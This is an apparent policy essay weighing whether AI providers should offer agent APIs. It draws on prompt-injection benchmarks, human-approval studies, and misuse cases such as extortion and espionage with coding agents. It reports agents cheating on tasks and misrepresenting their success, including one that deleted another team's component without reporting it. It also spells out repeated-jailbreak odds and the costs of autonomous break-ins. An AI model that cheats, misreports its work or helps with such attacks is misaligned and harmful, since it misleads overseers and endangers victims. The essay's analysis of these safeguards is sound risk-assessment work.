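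OpenAI points out that some common ways of restricting a script, such as the `vm` module in Node.js, are not security boundaries, so a developer could build a sandbox that looks isolated but isn't. A single script can also perform many actions, so a program that approves the script as a whole may approve a purchase along with the scrolling that led up to it. The environment where the script runs therefore has to enforce the limits.

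Some behaviors from the chat product carry over to the API without the screen that made them useful. The forum thread *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?* describes a case in which the model was preparing to confirm a message with the user, but the API returned an empty list of checks, so the developer's program had nothing to acknowledge.

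Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an automatic review that can assess an action before the agent takes it. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, applications that developers build on the Responses API or the Agents SDK do not inherit this review automatically, so developers have to add their own. OpenAI publishes the policy that its reviewer follows, which developers can use as a model.

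### Prompt injection in 2026

Newer models resist prompt injection far better than older ones in some tests but only moderately better in others. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites one of the largest improvements. When attackers could try several versions of an injection, they succeeded in 49.36% of browser scenarios against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 1.29% against its successor, Sonnet 4.6.

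*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* also tests whether published attacks still work. Earlier studies reported success rates of 42% to 98%, but mostly against models that companies have since retired, or against the weakest model in each study. In the paper's tests on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, none of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded. The benchmark uses four versions of the system message, which API developers control, so it is more relevant here than a test with a single fixed message. However, the researchers wrote the attacks by hand from known techniques, and an attacker who adapts to a new model may do better.

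*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, is less reassuring. Its attacks compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs on average. They compromised GPT-5.4 in 12.6% of runs, although that model withstood every multi-step attack in the other benchmark. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, so a more capable model is not always safer. The main results come from agents with no added defences, which is what developers get if they only connect a model to tools.

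Rates also depend on who is attacking. In the browser tests of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), most models refused openly malicious requests from the user, but several were much more vulnerable to instructions hidden in what they read. Gemini 3 Pro was the most susceptible to both, at 35.3% for direct requests and 62.2% for hidden instructions. Refusal training therefore defends better against openly malicious requests than against malicious web pages, which are the threat an honest developer most needs help with.

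These percentages can't be combined into a ranking. Gray Swan, a security company, tests models by replaying 85 recorded agent runs and inserting an attack partway through. It trained its attacking software against Claude models, and a replay can make a different model behave unexpectedly. For both reasons, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution in comparing models.

None of the figures compares a product with its own API under the same attacks, so they also don't show how much safety a chat product adds. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes two further defences in its product, a classifier that screens the content Claude reads and another that checks each action before it runs and either blocks it or pauses for the user's approval. Anthropic adds that the risk is "not zero". Parker (2025), of Google's Chrome security team, describes a layered defence for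 Chrome's own agent that combines fixed rules with statistical detection. A developer who runs an agent in another browser would have to find or build an equivalent.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the premise. An agent with no defences beyond its training can still fall for hidden instructions often enough to matter, and the provider's products add defences that a bare API may lack. These tests don't show how large the difference is.

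### Stricter than the chat product

A provider can restore many of the missing safeguards by running more of the agent on its own infrastructure. For example, OpenAI says the hosted sandboxes in its Agents API use the same infrastructure as Codex and ChatGPT. Developers who choose these sandboxes don't have to isolate the agent's code on their own machines.

Developers have to choose the settings for OpenAI's hosted sandbox, which can connect to the internet freely by default. They can cut off its access entirely or restrict it to a list of up to 100 exact host names, with a separate entry for every subdomain and redirect. With such a list, an injected instruction to send a customer's files to a server that isn't on it fails even if the model follows the instruction, although an attacker could still misuse a site on the list. OpenAI also lets developers keep passwords and other secrets outside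 the sandbox, where code written by the agent can't read their real values.

When ChatGPT's agent launched in July 2025, it could run code in its terminal, but OpenAI limited the terminal's network requests to downloading images, certain datasets and related information. The API's default limits today are far looser than that, although developers can make them stricter by switching off network access.

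Developers who connect their own machines to the Agents API can also turn on automatic review, which restricts network access and limits where the agent can write files. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* makes them responsible for separating one user or workload from another. Agents that share an environment can read the same files and credentials, so the firm with 300 bakeries would need a separate environment for each bakery.

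An application with one narrow purpose can be stricter than any general assistant. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, the agent opens the details of a parcel on a web page. The program permits only screenshots and left clicks on a single control. It checks the control's position again just before clicking, in case the page has changed since approval. It also blocks the page from loading anything from the internet and makes at most six requests to the model. A hidden instruction to open the user's email would fail because the agent has no way to do it. A chat assistant could not work under these limits, since its users expect it to visit whatever site they name.

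OpenAI offers an even more restrictive arrangement, called Decisions, for applications that know every permitted action in advance. The model picks an option from a fixed list, such as sending a customer's message to billing or to technical support, and the application approves and performs it. A prompt injection might make the model choose the wrong option, but it can't add one to the list.

These protections work best for developers who want them. The firm serving the bakeries has good reason to stop a hostile page from stealing its customers' passwords, and with a well-chosen sandbox it may protect them better than ChatGPT would. A fraudster using the same API will leave network access open and acknowledge every warning. The provider can then rely only on what it controls: the model's training, the checks on its own servers, and its power to stop a run or close an account.

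A managed agent API gives the provider more of that control, because the provider runs the harness and can make a safeguard compulsory. For example, it could require automatic review for risky tools or start every sandbox with the network off. Losing safeguards is a real drawback of selling access to a model alone, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to offer a managed agent API, where the provider has chosen to make many of the missing safeguards optional.

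## Human approval when software gives the instructions

The second premise in the case for withholding access is that an API removes the person who knows what the user wanted. A provider can run the harness, the sandbox and the monitors on its own servers, but it cannot supply this person. Whether an API removes them depends on who sets the task, who can stop it and who bears the result. When the bakery owner uses ChatGPT, she fills all three roles, because she asks for the flour, can refuse the order and pays the bill. With an API, different people can fill these roles, and the person who could stop the task may be asleep, or nobody may have that role.

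### Three ways to divide the roles

A developer might write a script that has an agent sort the files on her laptop while she works. She sets the task, can stop the program at any time, and loses the files if the agent deletes the wrong ones. The main difference from a chat product is that she has to build any pause for approval herself. If the script also emails strangers, they bear some of the consequences and can't stop it, but the same would be true if she had used ChatGPT.

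In the purchasing program for 300 bakeries, the software firm sets the task and the baker pays for a wrong order. The same would be true of a larger app with thousands of customers. The baker can stop an order only if the firm gives her a button and shows it to her in time. The firm has a reason not to, because every request for approval makes its product slower to use, and a wrong order costs it nothing directly. A contract can change this by requiring the firm to refund mistaken orders, which gives it a reason to ask first.

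Suppose a company has an agent clear old files from shared storage at two every morning. The employee who wrote the task has left the company. An engineer on call could stop the agent but isn't notified when it runs, and other teams lose any files it deletes by mistake. The premise is strongest in cases like this, but such jobs don't require an API, since ChatGPT also has scheduled tasks. A scheduled task in ChatGPT waits when an action needs approval, while a developer's job waits only if the developer has programmed it to.

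### Confirmations and watch mode in Operator

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI measured how often the model made mistakes with no safeguards and no attacker. It ran 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were possibly severe or to some degree irreversible. The agent sent an email to the wrong person, removed email labels in bulk twice, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication, and ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service. With only 100 prompts, the true rate of these worse errors could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%.

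OpenAI's main remedy was to train the model to ask for confirmation before finalising an action that affects the outside world. If a user wanted to delete every email under a certain label, for example, the agent would select the emails, say it was about to delete them and ask whether to proceed. In a test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, the model asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation. OpenAI thought confirmation was not enough for some tasks. It barred the agent from trading stocks, and in a test the model refused 94% of high-risk tasks such as banking transactions.

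Watch mode required the user to stay present for as long as Operator was on certain sites, such as email services, whereas a confirmation took only a moment. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused until they came back.

The agent that replaced Operator in July 2025 asked for approval at a similar rate overall, which OpenAI put at 91% and considered an underestimate. The rate was higher for the most serious actions, at 100% for completing financial transactions and for changing who can open a document, and 99.9% for sending high-stakes messages.

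OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. It did not publish the calculation, but the figure is close to what the 92% rate would produce if a person read every question and spotted every mistake. A simple model shows how much rests on that person. Let *r* be the share of harmful mistakes about which the agent asks, and *c* the share of those that whoever answers then catches. If all mistakes are equally harmful, confirmations prevent *r* × *c* of the harm. With *r* at 0.92, the results are:

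- A person who catches every mistake: 0.92 × 1 = 92%
- A person who catches half of them: 0.92 × 0.5 = 46%
- A program that approves everything: 0.92 × 0 = 0%

The agent asks for approval equally often in all three cases, so the provider's test of the model would give the same score. A program could also refuse every request, which would prevent as much harm as the perfect reviewer, but the agent would never send an email or place an order. That may still be the best default for an unattended job, with the refused actions saved for someone to review in the morning.

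Watch mode is harder to reproduce because the API has no page for a user to leave and the provider can't tell whether anyone is looking at the developer's screen.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The best observational evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on two sources. One is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session and see when users approve actions or interrupt. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. The calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic analyses each one separately because it can't reliably link them into sessions. Claude estimated from the context of each call whether a person was involved and how risky the action was.

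By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the product around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption requires someone to be present, so a program running alone loses this kind of supervision as well as the approvals.

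When software gives the instructions, the agent also has no one to answer its questions. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to get approval for an action. An unattended agent is therefore more likely to need an answer about what the user wants than approval for an action. A developer can answer some of these questions in advance with more detailed instructions, but can't foresee all of them.

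The API figures are evidence against a strong version of the premise. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. But human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

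In the sample, these percentages amount to roughly 270,000 calls with no apparent human involvement and 8,000 irreversible actions. Anthropic does not report how many calls fell into both groups, the number most relevant to the premise.

The data can overstate or understate human involvement. In manual checks, Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests with no real consequences. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, where people can run the code to check it. Agents that make many calls per task count for more than agents that make few. The data cover only one provider and end in early 2026, before OpenAI launched its Agents API.

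### Small failure rates over 10,000 runs

Even a rare fault produces many cases when software starts the tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat, meaning that they take a shortcut that appears to complete a task without doing it properly. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If those rates held for a company's own tasks, 10,000 runs would contain:

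- GPT-6.2 Astra: 10,000 × 0.008 = 80 cases of cheating
- Claude Fable 5.2: 10,000 × 0.041 = 410 cases

The estimates may well not hold for everyday tasks, because a test of cheating has to offer the agent a way to cheat and many everyday tasks offer none, though Gray Swan calls the test's tasks ordinary. The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, or 120 to 780 cases in 10,000 runs.

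In one scenario, which closely resembles the nightly clean-up job, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software components. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte component that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A person watching might have caught the deletion, but otherwise the other team would find out when its software failed to build.

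Evidence from real use points to a similar order of magnitude, although it measures something slightly different. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it could not convert. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to find cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

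Multiplying a rate by the number of runs also assumes that one run doesn't influence the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this assumption with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat did little to stop others from copying it, with 34% of agents cheating even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The agents had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which made cheating attractive, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But a developer whose agents share files or messages can't rely on a rate measured on single agents. The bakery firm would avoid most of this problem by running its agents in separate environments, which it needs to do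 anyway.

People can't make up for this by reading every run. At five minutes per run, reviewing 10,000 runs would take about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks. Reviewing a random sample of 500 would take about one week. If 0.8% of runs involved cheating, the sample would reveal about four of the 80 cases, so the firm would learn of the problem but still have to find and repair the other 76.

### Approval by habit

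Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that asking a person for approval provides real protection. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

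The testers caught the commands 13.6% of the time. Their rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only six that testers had stopped.

If a baker answered Operator's confirmations as carelessly as the average tester, *c* would be 0.136, and confirmations would prevent 12.5% of the harm instead of about 90%. That comparison is probably too harsh, because the testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose, whereas a baker who gets one question a week about her own money has good reason to read it. Anthropic was also promoting the feature that performed better. Its comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety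 systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would explain part of the gap.

Users don't approve everything by reflex, however. When Claude Code presented whole plans, users rejected 39% of them. Plans come up less often than commands and involve choices the user cares about. This suggests that developers should ask for approval rarely, and about decisions that only the customer can make. Nuro, an Anthropic customer, runs research agents unattended overnight in auto mode, and its staff review the finished code in the morning and decide whether to use it.

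Automatic review still leaves some decisions to people. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so an unattended job needs a plan for when that happens. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Limits that work with nobody present

Because a tired reviewer approves almost anything, a fixed limit may protect better than an approval prompt. The bakery firm could use several kinds. It could restrict the agent's permissions so that it can order only from the four approved wholesalers, and it could cap each order at $400. It could also place orders the evening before and let the baker cancel until six in the morning, so that mistakes can be reversed.

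Each limit has gaps. A cap of $400 per bakery still allows a faulty update to spend $120,000 across 300 bakeries in one night, so the firm also needs a cap on the total. A cancellation period helps only if somebody looks at the order before the period ends. A user could easily undo the eight minor errors in OpenAI's test, but only after noticing them. Nobody can take back a customer list once the agent has sent it to a stranger, so the firm has to limit the agent's access to private data. An order for the wrong kind of flour, at a normal price from an approved wholesaler, passes every limit. Only the baker would recognise it as a mistake, which is a good reason to keep requiring her confirmation for unusual orders.

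Some experimental evidence favors fixed limits over instructions to the model. Dang, who works for the security company Cogent, told five leading models to cheat and found that one fixed rule, applied when the agent called a tool, cut successful cheating by roughly 79% (*What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*).

Who can impose such limits depends on the form of access.

| Form of access | Permissions | Spending | Approval or a way to undo |
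|---|---|---|---|
| API to the model alone, or to computer use | Developer | Provider for model use, developer for purchases | Developer |
| Managed agent API | Provider for the harness and hosted sandbox, developer for its own tools | Provider for model use, developer for purchases | Provider for actions in the harness, developer for its own tools |
| Call that triggers an agent in the user's own assistant | User or employer, within the provider's rules | Provider for the number of runs, user for purchases | User, through settings the provider offers |
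| Unofficial automation of the chat product | Provider and account holder | Provider for model use, account holder for purchases | Provider, but the script can press the button |

ChatGPT's former agent mode shows how much a provider and an employer can restrict an agent without watching each task. OpenAI allowed Plus subscribers 40 agent requests a month, and scheduled runs counted towards the limit. In the Enterprise version, the feature was off until the customer's administrator turned it on. Administrators could then give certain roles access, choose which apps the agent could use and ask OpenAI to block particular websites. A managed agent API can have equivalents of all these controls, so an agent can still have limits when no one is watching it.

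Approval rules are hardest to apply to the developer's own tools. When an agent calls the bakery firm's ordering tool, OpenAI can see the tool's name and the details of the request, but not whether the firm's code places an order at once or saves a draft for the baker. OpenAI could require approval for every call to a developer's tool, but that would also interrupt harmless price lookups and bring back the constant prompts that people approve without reading. It could instead have developers declare which tools spend money or delete data, and require approval or a cap only for those, though a developer could still mislabel a tool to avoid the rule.

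## Whether API access makes misuse larger

A fraudster will mislabel every tool and approve every action, so limits that rely on the developer's honesty do little against deliberate misuse. The third premise in the case for withholding access is that an API makes such misuse larger, because software can start tasks by the thousand. A simple formula helps to test it:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

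An API most directly increases the number of attempts. Someone typing into a chat window might send a few dozen requests a day, while a script can send that many in a minute. Each attempt may also be more likely to succeed, since a developer can write a system message to counter the model's refusals. The harm from each success depends mainly on the victim. A retired teacher who sends her savings to a swindler loses the same amount whether he used a chat window or an API.

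API access can increase the harm from misuse that is limited by volume, such as fraud, spam and fake accounts. Suppose a swindler has an agent write to 1,000 people, one in 500 pays, and each victim loses $2,000. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.002 × $2,000 = $4,000. If an API lets him write to 100,000 people with the same success rate, the expected harm rises to $400,000. API access adds less to misuse that is limited by skill, such as breaking into a well-defended network. An attacker whose agent can't find a way in gains little from running it 1,000 times, because it will probably fail for the same reason each time.

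The hundredfold increase is the swindler's best case, because he also needs addresses to write to, email accounts that nobody has blocked, and a bank account that can receive the money. If he can deliver only 5,000 of the 100,000 messages, the expected harm is $20,000. An API increases fraud only until one of these other needs limits it, though an agent that can fill in forms may also help him meet some of them.

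### How much a monthly cap prevents

OpenAI relied on a volume argument in February 2025 when it assessed whether deep research could be used for mass persuasion, although it later said this work was separate from its API plans. The model argued well enough to be useful to a propagandist. Graders compared replies to posts from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and they rated the model's reply higher than a human's roughly 80% to 90% of the time. In another test, the model played a con artist and GPT-4o played a target with $100 to spend. The model obtained a payment in 36% of the conversations.

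OpenAI was less worried about mass campaigns because the model was slow and expensive to run and had low usage limits. OpenAI expected anyone running such a campaign to prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model.

The limits were low. The table shows what 1,000 reports in a month would have required on the $20 and $200 plans, using the February 2025 limits in Engadget's *OpenAI expands Deep Research to all paying ChatGPT users* and the higher limits OpenAI set in April. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), which the company updated as late as February 2026, lists no further change.

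| Plan | Limit, February 2025 | Accounts and cost for 1,000 reports | Limit, April 2025 | Accounts and cost for 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No access | Not possible | 5 | 200 accounts, $0 |
| Plus | 10 | 100 accounts, $2,000 | 25 | 40 accounts, $800 |
| Pro | 120 | 9 accounts, $1,800 | 250 | 4 accounts, $800 |

A developer needs one API key. OpenAI sets no monthly number of reports in its developer guide, and charges for what each report uses.

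The cap never made bulk research very expensive. In February 2025, each report cost about $2, and from April a person willing to open 200 free accounts could pay nothing. It was harder to open and run all those accounts without OpenAI noticing that they were connected. That is a significant obstacle for an amateur, but a smaller one for a criminal group that already buys accounts in bulk.

Once the cap is gone, the time each report takes does little to limit misuse. A report in ChatGPT took 5 to 30 minutes, so producing 1,000 of them one after another would have taken between three and a half days and three weeks. Through the API, a program can run many reports at once in the background and receive a notice as each one finishes. The delay still matters to someone who wants the model to argue with people live, but not to someone preparing material in advance.

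Developers still pay for computing. They can lower the cost by limiting how many searches and other tool calls the model makes per report, a setting that is available to propagandists as well as market researchers.

Only OpenAI's remark about cheaper models would still hold if deep research were in the API, but it doesn't support withholding the feature. If propagandists prefer cheap, fast models, and developers can already buy them, then keeping deep research out of the API prevents very little mass persuasion. A campaign could also use deep research to write one thorough report on a subject and a cheap model to turn it into thousands of posts, so even 10 reports a month would be plenty.

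The cap matters much more when every victim needs a separate report. OpenAI recognised that deep research could make it easier to assemble scattered personal information about someone, which would help a stalker or a fraudster who wants a convincing story for each target. In the company's tests, the released model complied with its rules on personal data on 98% of 200 machine-written prompts and 96% of 55 prompts written by staff. A version labelled "rails free" scored 78% and 69%.

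If those rates held for a fraudster's requests, he would get 20 to 40 improper answers from 1,000 requests. On a Plus account with 10 requests a month, he would wait two and a half to five months for one. The premise predicts this pattern, in which a small failure rate that hardly matters at chat volume yields a steady supply of dossiers at API volume. The real figures could differ a good deal, since he would choose his wording to get past the rules.

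However, a provider doesn't have to remove the cap when it opens an API. It could give each new key 10 reports a month and raise the number as it learns more about the customer. Anthropic already limits how often outside software can start a Claude Code task. Chat products, meanwhile, have become less restrictive. ChatGPT's paid plans now allow up to 720 event-triggered tasks a day, so a single account could start 1,000 in under two days if no other usage limit stopped it first. The difference in volume between ChatGPT and the API was large in early 2025 but has since narrowed because OpenAI added automation to ChatGPT.

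### Break-ins with coding agents

The best-documented abuse of autonomous agents came through a product made for people to use directly, and most of it was limited by the abusers' skill. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the scheme affected at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies, with ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also describes North Korean workers who used AI to obtain jobs fraudulently and a seller of AI-written ransomware.

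A month later, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets around the world and broke into some of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the company's full account.

In the formula's terms, both cases had few attempts and large harm per success. Seventeen victims is far fewer than an ordinary spammer targets. The attackers didn't need a managed agent API to automate their work, since a program can start Claude Code from the command line. Withholding such an API would probably not have stopped them.

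Later cases were larger, mainly because each success reached more people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and obtained over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Because one breach can harm so many victims, counting attempts alone would badly understate the harm.

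Anthropic reports that a hacktivist, several profit-seeking individuals and a state operator each attacked multiple victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. If so, a lack of skill now limits attackers less, and the number of attempts matters more, even for break-ins.

### Cases that involved an API

Not all of the known API cases support the premise that API access makes misuse larger. Microsoft (2025) found malware that used OpenAI's Assistants API, an earlier service for building agents, to pass messages between attackers and the machines they had taken over. Investigators discovered it in July 2025, after the intruders had been inside the victim's network for several months. OpenAI disabled the API key and account believed to be involved.

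The account had not used any of OpenAI's models. The attackers wanted a reputable online service where they could leave instructions and collect results, and many services without AI would have worked. This was literally misuse of an API, but it involved no autonomous agent, so refusing to sell agents through the API would not have affected it.

Stolen API keys are more relevant. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, the hacktivist worked with stolen keys, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from the companies they broke into. The attackers used one of these keys for about three weeks to compromise a French retail chain, probe an identity company and continue their attack on a nonprofit they had already breached.

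A stolen API key removes two of the usual restraints on volume. The thief doesn't pay the bill, so the price of each run doesn't deter him, and his requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. A stolen ChatGPT password also gives a thief somebody else's account, but a company's key may well have much higher limits than one person's subscription. Spending caps on a key would limit the damage, and a company that uses only $50 of API access a day has little reason to leave its cap at $5,000.

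Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's, depends on volume because a single output is worth very little. An API should therefore help greatly, and a company that the provider refuses to serve can use many false accounts to recover the lost volume. Anthropic lists distillation among seven areas of misuse, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* names the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek among those accused. One distillation case was the only misuse in the 2026 report to involve Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The harm is mostly commercial, though, and Anthropic is both the injured party and the accuser.

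### Comparing the routes

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct comparison. This Anthropic study covers 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Four in five had misused Claude Code. The researchers gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the actor appeared to be, how much the model contributed and how serious the actual or potential effects were. Actors who used only the chat product, only the API or only coding tools had "statistically indistinguishable risk profiles".

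The score describes how concerning one actor is, while the premise is about how many attempts that actor can make, so the premise could still hold even though API users scored no worse than anybody else. The researchers also add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so that an actor who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets attention. Multiplication would give that actor a score of zero. Adding is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate, but as the researchers acknowledge, the result doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and so it can't replace an estimate of expected harm.

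The study is better evidence about skill. An actor's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28. The actor behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100, but dozens of medium-risk actors used a comparable range of techniques. The software built around Claude Code set this actor apart, because it let the agent carry out one stage of an attack after another by itself.

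That finding gives the premise some support. APIs are meant for building software that chains an agent's tasks together, and a managed agent API supplies much of that software ready-made. But the attackers built their version around a coding product that anyone could subscribe to. An API would have saved them some engineering work, which matters less to a state-sponsored group than to an amateur who wants to copy the attack.

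Most actors in the study used the model for less ambitious tasks. About 69% used it to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines within a network they had entered. The share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers note that better detection may explain some of this increase, but they also saw more people of low or moderate skill attempting live operations.

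### What the counts leave out

Providers can report only the abuse they detect, and they publish only part of that. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Its 832 accounts are also a subset, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify what the actors did. A coding agent leaves a long record of commands, which gives investigators far more to classify than a few chatbot requests for phishing emails. This difference could explain some of Claude Code's 80% share.

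The share of misusers who used Claude Code also needs to be compared with the share of all Anthropic's customers who did, which the study doesn't give. Misusers would be no more likely than other customers to use Claude Code if 80% of all customers used it, but much more likely if only 20% did. A provider could settle this by publishing the number of bans per 10,000 active accounts for each access route.

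API abuse is probably harder to detect than abuse of a chat product. A developer's application may mix one fraudster's requests with those of thousands of honest customers, and under zero data retention the provider keeps no record to examine afterwards. Providers may also pass over fraud that takes small amounts from many people when choosing what to publish, because it makes a duller case study than espionage. The shortage of published cases of mass fraud through an agent API is therefore weak evidence about how common such fraud is.

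Comparing abuse before and after developers gained access would give better evidence. OpenAI opened deep research to developers in June 2025 and its managed agents in September 2026. If API access does make misuse larger, volume-limited abuse should have grown faster than ordinary use after those dates. Only OpenAI has the data to check this.

### Refusals when the attempts are cheap

Controlled tests avoid the problem of undetected abuse, because the researchers send the harmful requests themselves. In early 2025, OpenAI's deep research model responded safely in 97% of a standard set of tests and 89% of a harder set. It responded safely to 50% of the most difficult requests that testers had devised against another model, compared with 47% for GPT-4o and 62% for o1.

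Results from 2026 vary just as widely. Gemini 3 Pro carried out about a third of openly malicious browser requests, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI tried. The tests differ too much to compare results across years, since plain requests are far easier to refuse than jailbreaks that have worked before. Within OpenAI's cyber test, though, GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59%.

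An attacker can try again, and an API makes trying again almost free. If each attempt had an independent chance of getting through, the results would be:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 attempts: 1 − 0.59^10 ≈ 99.5% chance that at least one gets through
- GPT-6 Astra, 10 attempts: 1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%
- GPT-6 Astra, 100 attempts: 1 − 0.915^100 ≈ 99.99%

With the better model, a person typing prompts has to work much harder, but a script only has to run a little longer. The number of attempts can therefore affect the chance of success, even though the formula treats them as separate factors.

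The calculation overstates the attacker's prospects in two ways. First, a single answer is not a completed attack, and an agent that works for hours has many chances to refuse. Second, the attempts are not independent if the provider tracks them. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it monitors the account across conversations and makes the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests. A script that has failed 90 times may therefore face a stricter model on the next attempt. Whether the premise holds for a given API depends heavily on how well the provider links separate attempts.

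### When skill has a price

Tests in late 2026 greatly weaken the old assumption that most people couldn't break into a network however often they tried. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular measured the model's ability to attack real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, called elite.

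The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could carry out a complete attack on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and left no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, with no human help, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

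The costs are remarkable for work of this difficulty. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI released the two models less than three months apart, and in that time the median cost fell by about 60%.

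The test conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, so members of the public who send the same requests through the ordinary API should get refusals. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. Twelve successes out of twelve are also compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, even on this one network.

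Still, attacks could be profitable under much worse conditions. If alert defenders and unfamiliar systems cut the success rate to one in 20, and failures cost as much as successes, each successful break-in would cost $168 / 0.05 = $3,360. The lowest ransom demand in the 2025 extortion case was $75,000. If only one victim in ten paid that sum, the attacker would spend $33,600 on model use for each payment and still make a profit.

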